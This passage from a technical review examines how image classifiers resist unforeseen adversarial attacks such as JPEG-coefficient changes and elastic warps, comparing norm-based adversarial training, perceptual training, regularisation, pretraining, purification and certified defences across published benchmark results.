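| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | +32.8 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | +0.1 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | −4.5 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | −2.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | +4.5 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | −0.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | +1.3 |
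| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | +3.9 |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that L2 training outperforms L∞ training and recommend it as the baseline for unforeseen robustness. The L2-trained model's lead in UA2 comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, it averages 10.2% accuracy, compared with 10.4% for the L∞-trained model. The recommendation may still be right, but this comparison supports it only for JPEG.

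Both kinds of norm training improve elastic accuracy by about seven points, but the models still misclassify nearly nine in ten warped images. They also lower clean accuracy by at least 20 points. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a patch of one photograph into another, is more accurate both under the elastic attack (17.9%) and on clean images (78.6%). CutMix gives almost no protection against the JPEG attack, under which accuracy is 0.2%.

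Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy changes the ranking little but almost closes the gap between the CutMix model and the norm-trained models. The ratio is 23% for the CutMix model, 22% for the L∞-trained model and 21% for the L2-trained model, compared with 6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Norm training therefore does make predictions steadier under warping, but the CutMix model is about equally steady and makes fewer mistakes on clean images.

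### Is the JPEG result for L∞ training reliable?

The L∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 6.9% under the JPEG attack, which differs sharply from the results for other L∞-trained networks in the same edition. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional design, Swin is a more recent transformer design, and ViT is the standard vision transformer. The Swin-small figures come from a separate experiment on 1,000 images.

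| Network and training | Clean | JPEG | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L∞ | 54.5 | 6.9 | 11.8 |
| Swin-small, L∞ | 71.1 | 42.0 | 17.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ | 76.1 | 39.0 | 23.8 |
| ViT-base, L∞ | 76.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 |
| Swin-base, ordinary | 85.3 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 39.1 |

A typing error in the results table is unlikely. The eight published accuracies for the L∞-trained ResNet-50 average 9.96, which rounds to its published UA2 of 10.0. If the JPEG accuracy were really 36.9, UA2 would be 13.7. Any error would have to come from an earlier step, either the run itself or the choice of model.

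The low figure could also be real. The other networks are better classifiers, with clean accuracy above 70%, and most were trained at 4/255 instead of 8/255. (Kaufmann and colleagues give the ConvNeXt's training size as 8/255 in one place and 4/255 in another.) The second edition found that L∞ training at larger sizes can reduce transfer, though a drop from around 40% to 7% would be a very large effect for one doubling. Running the JPEG attack on ResNet-50s trained at both sizes would settle whether the figure is real.

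If the L∞-trained ResNet-50 had the ConvNeXt's 39.0% accuracy under JPEG, its UA2 would be 14.0, the same as the L2-trained model's. The May 2019 study also found that L2 training beat L∞ training against JPEG, but it doesn't support a gap of 33 points.

The lower rows of the table contain another warning. Ordinary training leaves the two large networks helpless against JPEG, yet they keep more accuracy under the elastic attack than any of the L∞-trained networks. The comparison is not controlled, because the networks differ in size, design and training data. But it suggests that a better network can bring more elastic accuracy than norm training does, whereas JPEG accuracy in this edition comes almost entirely from adversarial training. (DINOv2's doubtful 14.3% is an exception.)

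### Does L2 training help more against warps?

The 2019 work found that L2 training improved resistance to elastic attacks, and by more than L∞ training did. In October 2023, the two were level at 11.9% and 11.8%. The training sizes may explain the difference. On the 0–255 scale, an L2 size of 5 is 1,275, so the three comparisons were:

| Comparison | L∞ size | L2 size | L2 size divided by L∞ size | Outcome |
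|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, ImageNet | 8 | 1,275 | 159 | L2 ahead by 3.9 points of UA2, level on elastic |
| May 2019, ImageNet-100 | 1 to 16 | 300 to 4,800 | 300 | L2 ahead on elastic, JPEG and L1 |
| October 2023, ImageNet-100 | 8 | 4,800 | 600 | L2 ahead by 7.5 points of UA2 |

Relative to the L∞ budget, the L2 training budget in the 2023 ImageNet comparison was about half what it was in May 2019. Training on these smaller changes may be the only reason L2 training just matched L∞ training against elastic attacks, rather than beating it. However, the two ImageNet models have similar clean accuracy, so a defender willing to give up no more than about 20 points of it would find them equally good against these attacks. In the 2023 ImageNet-100 comparison, the L2-trained model led but had lower clean accuracy, at 71.6% against 79.7% for the L∞-trained model.

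Results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. Kaufmann and colleagues report a UA2 of 45.8 after L2 training at size 1 and 41.5 after L∞ training at 8/255. With a thousand times as much training data, including synthetic images, and perturbations half as large, the scores were 51.2 and 51.5. In another of their tables, an L2-trained model scores only 21.4, while an L∞-trained one scores 39.8. The L2 model is labelled as trained at size 2, but its accuracy on clean images is 95.5%, close to an ordinary network's 95.8%. Training on perturbations that large normally lowers clean accuracy much more, so the label may be wrong.

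The evidence therefore favours L2 over L∞ training as a starting point, but it does not show that L2 training is a good defence against warps. Warps were also generally the hardest attacks to resist on MultiRobustBench.

### Why L2 robustness may carry over to JPEG

The discrete cosine transform only rotates the axes, so it preserves the L2 norm of a change. A limit on the L2 norm of the pixel changes is therefore the same limit on the L2 norm of the coefficient changes. It does not preserve the L∞ norm, because the L∞ ball has corners that move when it rotates, like those of a square turned by 45 degrees. Raising all 64 pixels of a block by 8 satisfies an L∞ limit of 8 but changes the lowest-frequency coefficient by 64. Conversely, changing all 64 coefficients by 3 can change a single pixel by up to 21 levels.

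These statements are theorems about the transform, but explaining the 39.7% also requires an assumption about sizes, here that the medium JPEG limit of 3/255 means 3 raw units on the 0–255 scale, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The brightness channel has 50,176 coefficients, so changing them all by 3 gives an L2 norm of 3 × √50,176 = 672. A brightness change moves red, green and blue equally, which multiplies the norm by √3 and gives 1,164. Apart from rounding, every brightness change the attacker can make therefore lies inside the ball of size 1,275 on which the L2-trained model trained. Adding colour changes can raise the norm to about 2,465, so the ball doesn't contain the whole attack.

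The same calculation makes the L∞-trained model's 6.9% harder to explain. If the attacker changes every brightness coefficient by 3, the root-mean-square change per pixel is also 3. With random signs, fewer than one pixel in a hundred would then change by more than 8. Colour changes add to this, and an optimised attack need not resemble random signs. But most of the change would still lie within the L∞ limit, so on geometric grounds L∞ training should help noticeably, as it seems to for the ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin networks.

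If the limit is on quantisation steps instead, as it seems to have been in 2019, the attack can change high frequencies much more than low ones. Its allowed set is then a stretched box, which matches an L2 ball less well. So the idea that L2-trained models resist JPEG because the two sets overlap is a conjecture. It fits the ResNet-50 result but would fail if the units turned out to be very different.

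### Why warps are harder

A small warp changes a pixel by roughly its displacement times the local slope of the image:

$$x'_i-x_i\approx \nabla x_i\cdot V_i$$

Here ∇xᵢ is the slope at pixel i, in grey levels per pixel, and Vᵢ is the displacement.

The size of the resulting pixel change therefore depends on the photograph. If a hazy landscape has a typical slope of 2 levels per pixel and a sharp picture of a zebra has a typical slope of 20, moving each image by half a pixel in the direction of its slopes produces changes with L2 norms of about 388 and 3,880. For a model trained on L2 changes of up to 1,275, the first is well within the training range and the second is about three times the limit. The same elastic setting therefore tests the model within its training range on some images and far outside it on others.

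An image outside the ball loses the protection that training was supposed to provide, but the classifier may still label it correctly. The ResNet-50 results also count against the simplest version of this account. An L2 ball of radius 1,275 contains many small warps at sharp edges that an L∞ ball of radius 8 excludes, so L2 training should have helped more than L∞ training. Instead, their elastic accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other. Most successful warps may lie outside both balls, or norm training may help against warps for a different reason, such as making the network rely less on fine texture.

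A tester could distinguish these explanations by recording the L2 norm of the pixel change for each warped image. If a norm-trained model fails because warping moves images outside the ball, it should fail mainly on images whose norms exceed the size used in training.

### A task in which robustness to both attacks is impossible

The damage that elastic training does to other kinds of robustness needs a further explanation, since a network might in principle learn to resist both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a simple classification task in which no model can. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

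$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The strong feature x₀ agrees with the label with probability p₀, which is at least a half. Each weak feature contains almost no information about the label, but a classifier can add them up. With 10,000 weak features and α = 3, η is 0.03. The sum of the weak features averages 300 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

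An L∞ attacker with a limit of 2η = 0.06 can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average, moving their sum from 300 to −300, but can only slightly change the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but not the L1 attack, and the opposite is true of one that relies on the weak features.

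Tramèr and Boneh prove that no cleverer combination escapes. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least one half. A short argument shows why:

1. Start with inputs labelled +1, and let the L∞ attacker reverse the weak features. The strong feature now favours +1 and the weak ones favour −1.
2. Start with inputs labelled −1, and let the L1 attacker flip the strong feature. The strong feature again favours +1 and the weak ones −1.
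3. The two groups have exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. Whatever answer a classifier gives to such an input, it is right for one group and wrong for the other, so its two error rates add up to 1.
4. The same holds with the labels exchanged. Averaging over both labels and both attacks gives an error rate of at least one half, no better than always answering +1.

Their second theorem covers rotations and shifts, so it is more relevant to the elastic attack. They arrange the features on a grid, add a little random noise to the strong feature, and let an attacker use small rotations and shifts to move it to any of N positions. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them has no effect. A classifier that uses the strong feature may be unable to tell it from the weak ones after it moves, while a classifier that ignores those N positions must rely on the weak features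 and is vulnerable to the L∞ attack. The average error is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), a lower bound that approaches one half as N grows. Shifts of up to three pixels along each axis give N = 49 and 1/√N ≈ 0.14, but the bound can't be calculated for that case because the constant in the O term is unknown.

At a 2019 size of 3 or more, the elastic attack can produce all 49 of those shifts, apart from effects at the border. Giving an attacker more options cannot lower the error rate, so the bound on this task also applies to the elastic attack, but this reasoning does not extend it to the JPEG attack.

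The toy task rests on strong assumptions. It has two classes, its features are independent given the label, and the attacks are just large enough to reverse each kind of feature. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are closely related and an object can have many strong features, so changing one feature needn't hide the object. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such simple distributions don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that networks learn superficial patterns that share some properties with the toy task. This hypothesis leaves open whether a different training method could avoid the conflict.

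### Training on both kinds of attack

Experiments with real images show a milder conflict. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models on L∞ changes of 4/255, on rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels, and on both. They tested 1,000 images and tried every small rotation and shift, so the spatial results cannot be due to a gradient search getting stuck.

The L∞-trained model kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks. Under rotations and shifts it kept about 9%, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary model. Norm training gave the ResNet-50 a similarly small gain against elastic attacks. The model trained on rotations and shifts kept about 83% accuracy under rotations and shifts and 0.0% under L∞ attacks.

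Joint training computed both attacks on each training image and used the one with the higher loss. The resulting model classified 65.7% of images correctly under whichever attack was worse. A model that fully kept both kinds of robustness could have reached up to 71.0%, so joint training lost about five points. The models trained against a single attack scored only 8.7% and 0.0% on the same test.

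On ImageNet-100, Kang and colleagues had much less success at larger sizes. In August 2019, they used the same rule to train on L∞ changes of size 8 and elastic warps of size 4. The table gives accuracy on attacked images, with each attack's size drawn at random up to its maximum:

| Training | L∞, training images | L∞, validation images | Elastic, training images | Elastic, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
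| L∞ only | 81 | 74 | | |
| Elastic only | | | 88 | 76 |
| Both, first seed | 90 | 35 | 89 | 74 |
| Both, second seed | 89 | 47 | 90 | 44 |
| Both, ResNet-101 | 90 | 49 | 91 | 46 |

The jointly trained networks reached about 90% accuracy on the training images, so they had the capacity to fit both attacks, but they failed to generalise to new photographs. More training images might therefore help, unlike in the toy theorem, where no classifier could succeed even with unlimited data. Tramèr and Boneh found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where their jointly trained models reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

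Kang and colleagues report that the larger ResNet-101 does a few points better, but only compared with the second seed. The first seed's elastic accuracy is 28 points higher than the ResNet-101's. With so much variation between seeds, a single run of a larger network is weak evidence. Joint L∞ and elastic training worked at small sizes, with accuracies slightly below those of separate training, which matches the CIFAR-10 results.

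The relative scores in the second edition show the same pattern. Joint L∞ and elastic training reached an elastic UAR of at most 65, compared with 68 to 91 for elastic training alone. Joint L∞ and L2 training reached an mUAR of 50.9, only slightly above the 50.7 for L2 training alone.

A defence can also seem to transfer between attacks because the attacks used to test it are weak. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained model seemed to resist gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks but failed against attacks that used no gradients. Its first layer ignored any pixel value below a threshold, and most MNIST pixels are black, so small changes to them produced no gradient. A model trained jointly on all three norms learned the same thresholding and kept only 52% accuracy against the gradient-free attacks.

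A defence that withstands each attack separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use part of the perturbation budget for a rotation and shift and the rest for an L∞ change. On their CIFAR-10 model trained on both attacks, accuracy fell from 65.7% under the worse of the two separate attacks to 56.0% under the mixture. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ with L1 on CIFAR-10 had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. They prove that, for linear classifiers, mixing two norm attacks doesn't help the attacker, but that mixing an L∞ change with movement does help on their toy task if the classifier gives the strong feature the most weight. An elastic warp followed by a small pixel change is therefore a natural addition to the separate tests, particularly for a model trained on both.

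## Defences designed to generalise to unseen attacks

Norm training protects a classifier against warps and JPEG changes only as a side effect. Several groups have tried to build in this protection deliberately by training on a broader set of changes, penalising networks that react strongly to any change, cleaning the image before classification, or updating the model once a new attack appears. Many of these defences do much better than norm training against at least one attack, but their gains on the elastic and JPEG attacks of the 2023 benchmark are smaller than one would expect from the summary scores.

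### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from the attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Whatever method this attacker uses, the change must be too small for a person to see. A model trained on every such change would have covered small warps, small colour shifts and small pixel changes together. Nobody can compute human perception exactly, so they approximate it with LPIPS, the estimate of visual difference that MultiRobustBench also uses. It compares how a neural network responds to two images:

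1. Pass both images through a network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, and record what each layer outputs. At every position in the image, a layer gives a list of numbers, one per channel.
2. Scale each list to an L2 norm of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the pattern of responses counts and not their strength.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
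4. Join all the lists into one long vector φ(x) and measure the distance between the two vectors:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert \phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues limit their attacks to a distance of 0.5. If the network has five layers and the change is spread evenly, each list of responses turns by about 13 degrees.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of a norm. The attack is harder to run, because no simple rule brings an image back within an LPIPS limit. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore let the search leave the limit and charge it for doing so. For an image x̃ derived from x, the search maximises

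$$L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The full attack, called LPA, adjusts λ until the result lies within the limit. Training uses a faster version that skips this adjustment, so some training images exceed the limit. One form of PAT measures distance with a fixed AlexNet, and the other uses the network it is training.

To check whether LPIPS matches perception, they showed online workers an original and an attacked image for a second each and asked whether the two differed. Across the attacks and sizes, the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of workers who noticed a difference. This supports using LPIPS to compare attacks, but the correlation is between averages, so it doesn't guarantee that LPIPS matches perception for any single image.

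The tests include the JPEG attack of Kang and colleagues and a version of stAdv with a fixed limit on the warp. All the models are ResNet-50s, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, stAdv | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, stAdv | ImageNet-100, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 4.8 | 81.7 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
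| L2 | 85.0 | 7.8 | 75.3 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| stAdv itself | 86.2 | 53.9 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 3.7 |
| JPEG itself | | | 84.8 | 0.3 | 74.8 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 46.4 | 72.6 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 39.0 | 55.9 |

On ImageNet-100, PAT more than doubles L2 training's accuracy against stAdv warps, and on CIFAR-10 its AlexNet version beats the stAdv-trained model against those warps. Against JPEG, L2 training does slightly better than both PAT versions. When the attacker can pick the worst of five attacks for each image, the better PAT model keeps 32.5% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 12.3% for the L2-trained model.

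The L∞-trained ResNet-50 in the 2023 benchmark had a strangely low JPEG accuracy of 6.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 with 100 classes, which scored 10.8% after L∞ training (the L∞ row) and 56.6% after L2 training, so an error in the 2023 run seems less likely. Why L∞-trained networks of other designs do so much better against JPEG remains unexplained.

The main objection to PAT is that the full LPA attack, which PAT's developers also created, reduces the most robust model in the study to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. PAT therefore falls far short of its goal of resisting every change that people can't see. It provides useful resistance to several narrower attacks, but an attacker with access to the model has no reason to use only those.

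Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT on their eight core attacks in October 2023, using ImageNet-100:

| Training | Clean | UA2 | UA2 as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 | 4% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 | 22% |
| L2, 4,800/255 | 71.6 | 25.0 | 35% |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 | 35% |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4 | 29.5 | 43% |

The best norm-trained baseline scores 22.6 in their main text but 25.0 in the table, so PAT leads by either 3.6 points or 1.2. The appendix puts the lead at 3.5, which roughly fits the text but not the table. If the table is right, PAT and L2 training keep the same share of their clean accuracy, and PAT leads because it makes fewer mistakes on unattacked images. There are no separate elastic and JPEG scores for these models, so the benchmark can't confirm the large gain on warps that Laidlaw and colleagues found.

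### Penalising the spread of a network's outputs

The last row of that table adds variation regularisation, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed in 2022. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the largest gap between the network's outputs on any two attacked versions of the same image. Let h(x) be the network's list of logits, its raw scores for the labels, and let C(x) be the set of images that the training attack can make from x. The penalty, averaged over the training images, is

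$$V_C(x)=\max_{x',\,x''\in C(x)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2$$

Suppose the training attack produces two versions of a cat photograph, with logits for "cat" and "dog" of (5, 1) and (2, 1). Both are classified correctly, so accuracy does not reflect the difference between them. The penalty is 3, the distance between the two pairs of logits. This distance is penalised because a slightly larger change to the image, or one of a different kind, might move the logits past the decision boundary.

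A short argument connects the penalty to unseen attacks. Suppose the unseen attack's set T contains the whole training set of changes C, and that the loss ℓ changes by at most M times the distance between two lists of logits. The worst image in T and the worst image in C both lie in T, so their logits are at most V_T apart, and

$$\max_{x'\in T}\ell(h(x'),y)-\max_{x''\in C}\ell(h(x''),y)\ \le\ M\,V_T(x)$$

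Training can only reduce V_C, since nobody knows T. The bound therefore helps only if a network whose outputs vary little over C also varies little over T, which is an assumption about networks. The elastic attack's set doesn't contain an L∞ ball, because no warp can alter a patch of even colour, so the argument applies only if T includes the norm-bounded changes as well as the warps.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that one set contain the other. Its penalty, adversarial L2 regularisation (ALR), measures the distance from the clean image's logits to the furthest logits among the attacked images. If the clean image belongs to C, variation is between one and two times the ALR distance, by the triangle inequality.

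Their theorem compares the average losses 𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂ under two attacks, where attack 1 does more damage. With probability at least 1 − ρ over a sample of n images,

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

where B is the largest possible loss. The proof idea is to go through the clean image. The loss can't rise by more than M times the first distance on the way from the clean image to attack 1, and it can't differ by more than M times the second between the clean image and attack 2. The last term covers sampling error, and for 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05 it is about 1.4% of B.

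The first distance bounds the gap by itself, because an attacker can nearly always leave the image alone, which makes 𝓛₂ at least the clean loss. That distance belongs to the more damaging attack, which is usually the unseen one. Dai and colleagues take the theorem to mean that penalising either attack's distance should narrow the gap, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that penalising L2 changes will help against warps, and only experiments can show whether it does.

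They trained networks on one norm attack, with and without a penalty, and tested them on stAdv and the core 2023 attacks at their medium sizes. The clean accuracies suggest that the dataset is CIFAR-10. "Noise" is a penalty that needs less compute and compares the logits for a clean image with those for a copy with random uniform noise added.

| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | stAdv | Elastic | JPEG |
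|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | None | 91.1 | 0.8 | 45.1 | 64.2 |
| L2 | Variation | 90.0 | 13.4 | 48.4 | 66.6 |
| L2 | ALR | 89.6 | 17.4 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
| L2 | Noise | 88.3 | 26.2 | 46.8 | 64.1 |
| L∞ | None | 85.5 | 6.3 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| L∞ | Variation | 82.6 | 19.0 | 52.0 | 54.7 |
| L∞ | ALR | 83.2 | 19.5 | 49.8 | 53.9 |
| L∞ | Noise | 78.0 | 42.3 | 49.2 | 60.1 |

Variation and ALR give similar results, as expected given how closely related they are. Both raise stAdv accuracy by 12 to 17 points, but elastic accuracy changes by less than four points in every row, and sometimes falls. This is odd because both attacks warp the image. A possible reason is that the elastic attack was too weak to reveal differences between the models. Dai and colleagues used the benchmark's default settings, and on CIFAR-10 those settings may not let the search reach the size limit. Rerunning the elastic evaluations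 with steps several times longer would be an easy way to check.

Dai and colleagues tested norm robustness with all or part of AutoAttack but ran only 20 steps of stAdv, so a stronger search might remove some of the stAdv gain. The gain also depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. With an ALR weight of 1 instead of 0.5, a similar L2-trained network kept 48.2% accuracy under stAdv. A defender who chooses the weight based on stAdv accuracy has tuned the defence on the test attack.

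### Learned noise

Some defences train the classifier against attacks in several norms at once, in the hope that it will also resist unseen attacks. Madaan, Shin and Hwang's Meta Noise Generator (2021) is a separate network that learns what noise to add to the training images so that the classifier learns to resist L∞, L2 and L1 attacks.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that it reaches a UA2 of 51.1 on CIFAR-10, up from 21.4 for "the best" norm-trained baseline. However, an L∞-trained model in the same table scores 39.8, which reduces the gain from 29.7 points to 11.3, the figure used in the appendix. The 21.4 belongs to an L2-trained model whose label looks wrong. Elsewhere in the same edition, a model trained on L2 changes of size 1 scores 45.8, which would reduce the gain to 5.3 points.

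Plain norm training can also match the generator with enough data. The networks trained on a thousand times as many images, most of them synthetic, scored 51.2 and 51.5. Learned noise may still be better for a defender without such data, but the result doesn't show that resisting several norms makes a model resist warps or JPEG changes. UA2 averages over all eight attacks, and no per-attack scores are given for the generator.

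Xie, He and Fang (2026) later tested the generator directly on warps in *TaFD*, which proposes a competing defence. They trained the generator and several rivals on five attacks, including stAdv. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, the generator kept 20.4% accuracy under stAdv, while simply averaging the loss over the five attacks gave 40.6%. The generator's L∞ accuracy was 39.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100, so the method seems hard to train reliably outside its original setting.

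### PixMix

PixMix is an augmentation that blends training photographs with structured pictures such as fractals. It involves no attack, and alone it gives little protection. Its value comes from combining it with L∞ training, as these CIFAR-10 results from October 2023 show:

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone (a smaller network) | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
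| L∞, 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

The combination improves both clean accuracy and robustness, which is rare among these defences. It also adds little computation, because blending two pictures takes far less time than running an attack. Accuracy may have risen most against Wood, Kaleidoscope and Gabor, three of the eight attacks, because they lay a pattern over the photograph, much as PixMix does in training. Without separate scores for each attack, it is impossible to tell whether accuracy against elastic or JPEG attacks rose at all. The experiment also used only CIFAR-10.

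### Large-scale pretraining

Pretraining can raise UA2 without any attack or robustness technique. In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden parts, and then learns labels. Kaufmann and colleagues compared two generations of ConvNeXt at equal size. The second adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer.

| Parameters | First generation, clean | First generation, UA2 | Second generation, clean | Second generation, UA2 |
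|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 28 million | 82.1 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 9.8 |
| 89 million | 83.8 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 14.9 |
| 198 million | 84.3 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 19.1 |

UA2 rises by 4.7 to 8.5 points while clean accuracy rises by at most 1.5 points, so better general accuracy can't account for all of the improvement. However, the comparison changes both the pretraining and the new layer, so their effects can't be separated. The text also reports a UA2 of 19.1 for the much larger ConvNeXt-V2-huge, but the results table lists 17.7 for that model and 19.1 for the 198-million-parameter model.

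Pretraining helps more against the elastic attack than against JPEG. ConvNeXt-V2-huge keeps 42.5% accuracy under the elastic attack and none under JPEG. This may be because slightly bent objects resemble things in ordinary pictures, whereas an optimised pattern of frequency changes resembles nothing the network has seen. That explanation is a guess, but the result shows that a defender worried about JPEG attacks can't rely on pretraining.

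### Purification

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) purifies an input image by adding random noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. The diffusion model is trained only on clean photographs, so every attack is unseen, and the same purifier can protect any classifier.

The method suits small pixel changes. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 40 grey levels and the attacker has changed each value by at most 8, the noise hides the attack. The diffusion model then fills in what a natural photograph would probably contain, which removes most of the attacker's pattern.

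Warps are harder to remove. If an attacker moves the edge of a roof by one pixel, the result is still a plausible photograph of a roof. The edge remains clearly visible through the noise, so the diffusion model will redraw it in its new position. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to move the edge back. The purifier can still help if the attack depends on fine irregularities in the warp, because noise obscures these, but it can't be expected to undo a smooth bend or a shift. JPEG changes fall in between. One step of the finest JPEG pattern changes pixels by up to 24 levels, less than the noise in this example, whereas a low-frequency change survives as a faint patch of light or dark.

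Gradient masking can also make a purifier appear to resist warps when it doesn't, so a useful first test is one that needs no gradients. The tester can shift and rotate each image over a grid, as Engstrom and colleagues did, then purify every version and count the images whose versions are all classified correctly. This takes hundreds of purifications per image, so the sample will have to be small.

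### Certified defences against deformation

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds, whereas a certified defence proves for a given image that no change in a stated set can alter the label.

In 2021, Ruoss and colleagues computed the range of values that each pixel can take under any allowed displacement. In the worked example from the elastic attack, the four neighbouring values are 200, 40, 180 and 60, so a lookup point that can move anywhere between them can produce any value from 40 to 200. A verification program then follows these ranges through the network and checks whether it gives the correct label for every combination of pixel values. The ranges include combinations that no real warp could produce, so the proof can fail even when the classifier is safe. Requiring neighbouring displacements to be similar rules out some of these combinations, but the ranges still widen quickly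 with the size of the warp. At an elastic ε of 8, each pixel can draw on a 17-by-17 block, which in a detailed photograph covers almost every value from black to white.

DeformRS takes a statistical route called randomised smoothing. For sideways and vertical shifts, the defence classifies many randomly shifted copies of the image and returns the most common label. If the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels along each axis, and the winning label has a probability of at least p, then no shift shorter than

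$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. (This ignores effects at the border.) With σ = 2 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 4.7 pixels.

Shifts have only two variables. The same formula is of little use for a free displacement field with 100,352 variables, because R then limits the L2 norm of the whole field. Moving every pixel of a 224-by-224 image one step to the right produces a field with a norm of 224. Even with p = 0.9999, covering that shift would take random displacements with a standard deviation of about 60 pixels, which would scramble any picture. In practice, useful guarantees exist for small warps or for families with few variables, such as rotations and scalings.

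The larger limitation is that certified defences guarantee robustness only to a family of attacks that the defender must specify in advance. A certificate for rotations gives no information about robustness to elastic warps that aren't rotations, or to changes in JPEG coefficients.

### TaFD and routing by frequency

When a network is trained on many attacks at once, the attacks can interfere with each other, as joint L∞ and elastic training showed. Xie and colleagues explain part of this with geometry. For the network to classify well, its loss must respond to some useful direction u in the space of pixel changes, so the gradient g must satisfy g·u ≥ m for some margin m. If the network must also ignore colour shifts, g can have no component along the colour directions. Take u = (3, 4), let the first axis stand for colour, and set m = 10. Without the colour requirement, the shortest possible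 gradient has length 10/5 = 2. With it, g must point along the second axis, and its shortest possible length is 10/4 = 2.5. The longer gradient lets a small L2 change raise the loss by 25% more.

Their analysis concerns colour, but it also applies to small warps. When the displacements are tiny, the pixel changes are proportional to them, so the possible changes form a set of directions, as colour shifts do.

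Their remedy, Threat-aware Frequency Decoupling (TaFD), uses separate parts of the network for different kinds of attack:

1. Measure how each known attack distributes its energy over low, middle and high frequencies, in brightness and in colour.
2. Group attacks with similar profiles into "threat domains", six by default.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise the domain from the attacked image.
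4. At several points in the main network, split the features by frequency and send them through a set of weights reserved for that domain.

The stAdv results, with training on L∞, L2, colour, stAdv and a fifth attack that uses a generative model, depend strongly on the network:

| Dataset and network | TaFD, clean | TaFD, stAdv | Best rival, stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 93.5 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
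| CIFAR-10, MobileViT | 90.2 | 38.4 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 73.4 | 22.2 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileViT | 66.4 | 19.9 | 15.3 |

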